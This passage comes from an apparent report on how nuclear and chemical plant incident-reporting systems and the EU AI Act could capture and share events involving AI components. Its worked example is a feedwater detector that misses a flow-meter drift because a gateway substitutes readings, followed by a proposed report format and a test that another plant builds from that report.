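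| IRIS, the database of the US operators' institute, INPO | US nuclear operators | Many failures too minor for a legal report | Mainly members |
| US licensee event reports | US nuclear operators, by law | Events that meet legal criteria | Anyone |
| eMARS | EU governments by law, some others voluntarily | Major chemical accidents and a few near misses | Anyone, but without the site's name |
| US Chemical Safety Board | Owners of US plants, by law | Releases that kill, seriously injure or do substantial damage | Anyone can read the board's investigations |

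The IRS began in 1980 and had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. The IAEA and the NEA run it jointly, and similar systems cover research reactors and fuel cycle facilities. Each report describes an event, its cause, the corrective actions and the lessons. Countries sent 258 reports in 2012–2014 (NEA) and 246 in 2015–2017 (NEA, 2020). That is about 80 a year from more than 400 reactors, whereas a single plant may write 14,600 condition reports a year. The IRS therefore receives only events that somebody has already recognised as instructive.

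National coordinators also meet to discuss incidents. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes a meeting in autumn 2025 where participants from 23 countries heard more than 20 presentations and considered whether similar events could happen in their own countries.

WANO belongs to the operators. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that WANO has more than 35 years of operating experience from about 400 units and now examines around 60 performance indicators every quarter. It uses AI tools to help predict which plants are declining. The predictions come from one model applied to more than 400 reactors, so an error in it could direct help to the wrong plants.

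*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) compared the two US nuclear reporting channels, the legally required licensee event reports and IRIS. Of 1,580 licensee event reports from 2016 to 2023, 43 concerned digital instrumentation and control, and 20 of those involved software. The digital share of these reports rose from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent over the period. The study found 636 digital failures in IRIS from 1997 to 2023. Licensee event reports usually explain causes and consequences better, while IRIS captures more of the routine problems.

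Chemical plants have a higher reporting threshold. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, requires governments to report serious accidents within a year, such as those that kill someone or do at least €2 million of damage on site. Governments may also report near misses of particular technical interest. In the United States, owners must notify the Chemical Safety Board of a serious release within eight hours, and the board chooses which accidents to investigate. The board's future has been in doubt since the White House proposed closing it in 2025. If an AI controller nearly overfilled a vessel and a conventional trip stopped it, the incident would not normally be reported through either channel.

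#### Where an AI event would go

It is not known whether any of these channels already contains a report of an event involving AI. The IRS and IRIS are closed to the public, and in the public channels a reader would have to work out from the event description that AI was involved.

The known categories closest to AI cover digital equipment. Liu and colleagues began their IRIS search with the category "Digital/Cyber/Instrumentation Condition", but had to discard about 70 per cent of its 2,104 events as unrelated to digital failures. Their listed search terms for the legal reports include "software" and "computer" but nothing specific to AI. The IAEA manual for coding IRS reports has nine fields, including the failed component, the cause and the nature of the error. It is unlikely to have a dedicated code for AI, because its drafting meetings took place in 2019, before plants had language models.

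Under such a scheme, the missed drift would probably enter the records as a flow meter fault with a software cause. Someone who later searched for failures of AI detectors would not find it. Adding a field for whether an AI component was involved, with "unknown" as an option, would solve most of this problem without a new database.

### What US, UK and Canadian plants must report

The three countries' reporting rules focus on what happened to the plant, whatever technology caused it. In the missed-drift event, the reactor may have run slightly above its licensed power, which could make the event reportable. If the technician had reconnected meter B a week earlier, the detector would probably have caught the drift while it was still small. The plant would then have had nothing to report to the regulator, although the gateway fault would have been just as serious.

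Under the long-standing rule in the United States, an operator has 60 days to file a licensee event report. Reportable events include operation that the technical specifications prohibit, many unplanned reactor trips, and a single cause that disables several independent channels. Operators must notify the NRC of the most urgent events within hours.

In the United Kingdom, a standard condition of every nuclear site licence requires the operator to make arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) helps determine which incidents operators must report to it.

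In **Canada**, CNSC's regulatory document REGDOC-3.1.1 lists the events that power plants must report, and also requires regular reports on safety performance.

These differences affect how easily each country could add AI to its reporting. A UK operator could write AI criteria into its own arrangements without waiting for a new law. Canada's regular reports would suit monthly counts of overrides, rejected outputs and drift signals, which rarely qualify as events on their own. The US system is the most useful to outsiders because the reports are public, but its criteria leave out most near misses.

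### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates AI systems themselves. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its supplier, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority.

A serious incident is one in which a malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to:

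- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting on the provider of a system in critical infrastructure, the provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

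The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI component that helps to protect a nuclear power station could qualify because the station supplies electricity. A chemical works does not usually supply any of these, but its AI could be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside conformity assessment. A document search assistant would probably not qualify. The feedwater detector is a borderline case because it has no safety function, but the Act also defines a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property.

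An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect on plants before then. Systems already in service when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a plant also needs to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

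Even with the Act fully in force, the missed drift would not count as a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and the plant kept running. Another article requires a provider that finds its high-risk system does not comply with the Act to inform users, where applicable. That would work somewhat like a product recall, but only if the supplier decides its product is at fault. Here, the supplier could reasonably have blamed the gateway.

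### What happened to COMPSIS

The nuclear industry has tried before to share information about failures of a new technology. The NEA ran the Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) project from January 2005 to December 2011 because few countries had seen enough computer failures to draw conclusions from their own experience.

A coordinator in each country entered events on a secure website, using common guidelines for describing causes and effects. An institute in Halden, Norway, checked the entries before they were published to members. The coordinators protected confidential information, and the website had separate public and restricted areas. The project cost €100,000 a year, according to its web page, NEA's *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project*.

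The final report, NEA's *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project* (2012), counts 99 events, 82 of them published. Sixteen of the published events were common-cause failures. At €100,000 a year, the project cost about €7,000 per event collected, excluding the coordinators' own work.

Members studied 40 events in detail. In one, a technician accidentally shone a torch into the end of a fibre-optic cable, and the generator's voltage controller failed. In another, heavy traffic on a plant network cut power to a reactor's water circulation pumps, and the operators shut the reactor down. At another plant, staff reloaded the wrong version of a program, which triggered an unnecessary protective action. Weak requirements were among the most important causes of software and system failures. The study also concluded that plants should manage configuration data, such as alarm limits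 and input addresses, as strictly as software. These lessons apply to the equipment around an AI component.

#### Why there were so few events

The final report gives several reasons. Many plants still had conventional control equipment. A redundant system kept working when one processor failed, so the plant might not report the failure. Investigations took a long time, and some coordinators lacked the resources to enter events promptly. France and Canada, which had many digital systems, did not take part, and Japan left after the first period. Some stakeholders had also expected the project to supply figures for risk assessments much sooner than it could.

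The members wanted to continue COMPSIS, although they thought a database fit for quantitative analysis might take a decade. Instead, the NEA moved the work into its International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which offered to take it on at no additional cost. The NEA does not state why COMPSIS ended, but slow growth and the cost of a separate project are plausible reasons.

ICDE has run since the 1990s, but *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports only ten digital events among its 2,197. That is fewer than the 16 common-cause failures in COMPSIS, so the transfer from COMPSIS may have been incomplete or ICDE's criteria stricter. ICDE also requires one cause to impair at least two components, which excludes the 47 single failures that COMPSIS had published. Five of the ten digital events disabled every redundant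 component, compared with 8 per cent of all ICDE events. The sample is too small to show that digital failures are worse, and total failures are probably easier to notice.

#### What this implies for AI

A separate AI database with a few volunteer countries would probably have the same shortage of events. Adding AI fields to the IRS, IRIS and national systems would be easier because their coordinators already collect reports.

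ICDE has a useful rule for encouraging countries to contribute. A country that submits all its events for one type of component over a given period gets access to every other country's events for that component and period, even if it had few of its own. Under the same rule, a country with two AI detectors and no misses could take part on equal terms, and its record would count as evidence.

Other parts of ICDE would need to change. Chatri and colleagues describe its basic unit as a set of similar components in one system at one plant. Twenty plants with one feedwater detector each would be 20 sets of one, so a flaw in all of them might never count as a common-cause failure, although ICDE has studied failures across several reactors as a special topic. ICDE also takes 18 months to two years to go from the first draft of a guideline to exchanging data, and another two to four years to publish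 a report. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times, so plants need a quick warning about AI events before the careful analysis is done.

### Proposals and partial models

In 2025, Verma and Williams called for an AI observatory for the nuclear sector. It would start with an annual international survey of how people in the industry use AI, publish the findings on a website, and hold workshops to bring together nuclear experts, AI experts and members of the public. For uses that companies cannot disclose, Verma and Williams suggest a confidential review board that would publish only trends and recommendations.

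The observatory would record uses of AI rather than failures, but its records could help in calculating failure rates. Liu and colleagues found that existing records often lack device identifiers, operating hours and the number of demands, so nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate. Five missed detections represent a higher rate per plant if three plants have the detector than if 60 do. A survey could supply the number of plants, although an annual one would be out of date for models that change every few months.

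General databases of AI incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from news reports. They are useful for finding kinds of failure that have occurred in other industries, such as chatbots inventing sources. But a plant's near misses seldom reach the news, and Ezell and colleagues found that public entries usually lack the details an investigator needs.

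RegLab #1 recommended work on common metadata structures and taxonomies, according to OECD NEA. Metadata means the standard facts attached to each record, such as the model's version, and a taxonomy is an agreed list of categories. Without shared categories, one plant might record an event as "sensor fault" and another might record the same kind of event as "AI miss", and nobody would connect them. The regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada all support RegLab, so it would be a natural place to agree on the terms.

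The IAEA also has a working group on AI, with 30 member states and more than 130 experts. IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations* lists the group's seven task forces, which cover subjects such as benchmarking, cybersecurity and training. None has event reporting as its stated task. The group's meeting in Vienna from 30 November to 4 December 2026 invites presentations on lessons learned, which would be an opportunity to propose adding event reporting.

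### What a usable shared report contains

A report is useful to another plant if its engineers can decide from it whether they have the same problem and then test for it. For the missed drift, it might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI component and use | Detector of faulty feedwater sensors, with the supplier's name and version number; alarms go to a maintenance engineer |
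| Connected equipment | Plant computer and data gateway, with the version of the September update |
| Event | The detector missed a flow meter drift for three days after the error reached 2 per cent of range |
| Plant state | Full power, steady, neighbouring meter out for calibration |
| Consequence | Calculated reactor power about 0.8 per cent too low |
| What ended it | The technician reconnected the neighbouring meter |
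| Cause and evidence | The gateway dropped the mark on substituted readings; a replay without the copied reading produced an alarm |
| Experience so far | 14 months in service, five real faults with one miss, 2,800 inserted faults |
| Who should check | Any plant whose computer substitutes readings, whichever AI component it uses |
| Test scenario | Starting state, sequence of events, correct response, pass mark and variants |

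The field for connected equipment matters because the flaw was in the gateway. If the report named only the detector, a plant with a different detector and the same gateway would ignore it. The evidence for the cause needs its own entry because causes are often missing. In the IRIS data that Liu and colleagues examined, 61 per cent of software-related events and 89 per cent of hardware-related events had no known cause. A plant should still share an unexplained miss, labelled as such, because the explanation may emerge only when another plant reports something similar.

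#### Turning the report into a test elsewhere

In a hypothetical example, a second plant receives this report. It has three flow meters on each feedwater pipe instead of two, and a different supplier's detector. Its engineers first check whether the problem could exist there. They disconnect one meter during planned maintenance and look at what the detector receives. Their plant computer replaces the missing reading with the last good value, and their gateway drops the mark too.

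They then adapt the scenario, keeping the drift at 0.2 per cent of range a day but choosing their own meters. They include a power change because a frozen reading is most misleading when the true flow is changing. They insert the fault into a copy of their plant data and run the detector. At steady power, it identifies the drifting meter within four hours, helped by the third meter. During a power change, it flags the frozen reading first and takes six hours to identify the drift, which is too late.

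The second plant has found a weakness that the original event did not reveal. It adds the scenario to its catalogue, corrects the gateway and sends its result back through the same channel. A plant should send its result even if its detector passes, because silence could mean either that the detector passed or that nobody read the report. If a dozen plants run the scenario and all pass, others can give it a lower priority.

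Suppliers will also see the shared scenarios and may train the next version of their systems on them. Such training is useful, but it makes the published scenarios weaker tests, as leakage does, because the system has already seen them. Each plant should therefore keep a few variants private, with different meters, drift speeds or plant states.

### Obstacles to sharing

A supplier may object that a report would reveal confidential details of its product. The report needs to include the version number and the component's behaviour, but not the network's internal values or the training data. Restricted access has protected confidential information in COMPSIS and similar projects. A harder problem is that the supplier may be the only organisation that knows which plants use the model. The contract should require the supplier to warn all of them. The plants should also report through their own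 channels, because a supplier has an interest in describing a fault as limited to one plant.

**Security.** An attacker could learn from the missed-drift report that a copied reading can hide a false one. Plants can send the technical details to designated users at once and publish a summary after the repair. But a refinery with the same gateway has no access to the nuclear channels, so it would remain exposed until the summary is published. An early public notice could advise plants to check whether their AI components can recognise substituted readings. This would give plants enough information to start a test and help an attacker much less than the full report would.

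**Liability.** A company's lawyers may fear that a candid report will become evidence in court. US law bars lawsuits for damages from using the Chemical Safety Board's findings, and eMARS omits site names, but neither protects a plant's own voluntary reports. US nuclear operators have filed public event reports for decades, so this fear need not prevent reporting that the law requires. Voluntary reports of near misses are more vulnerable, so confidential channels such as WANO suit them better. Receiving reports also carries a risk, because a plant that ignored a warning may be harder to defend than one that never received it.

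Plants should share their individual results and conditions as well as a pooled rate, because an average can hide one plant's poor result. If nineteen plants have a miss rate of 3 per cent and one has a rate of 43 per cent, the average is 5 per cent. Differences in equipment matter less when plants share the causes of failures. Chatri and colleagues report that when a common cause disables every redundant component, the reason is more often human action in design or operation than a manufacturing defect. A plant with a completely different detector can still mistakenly treat a gateway update as office software.
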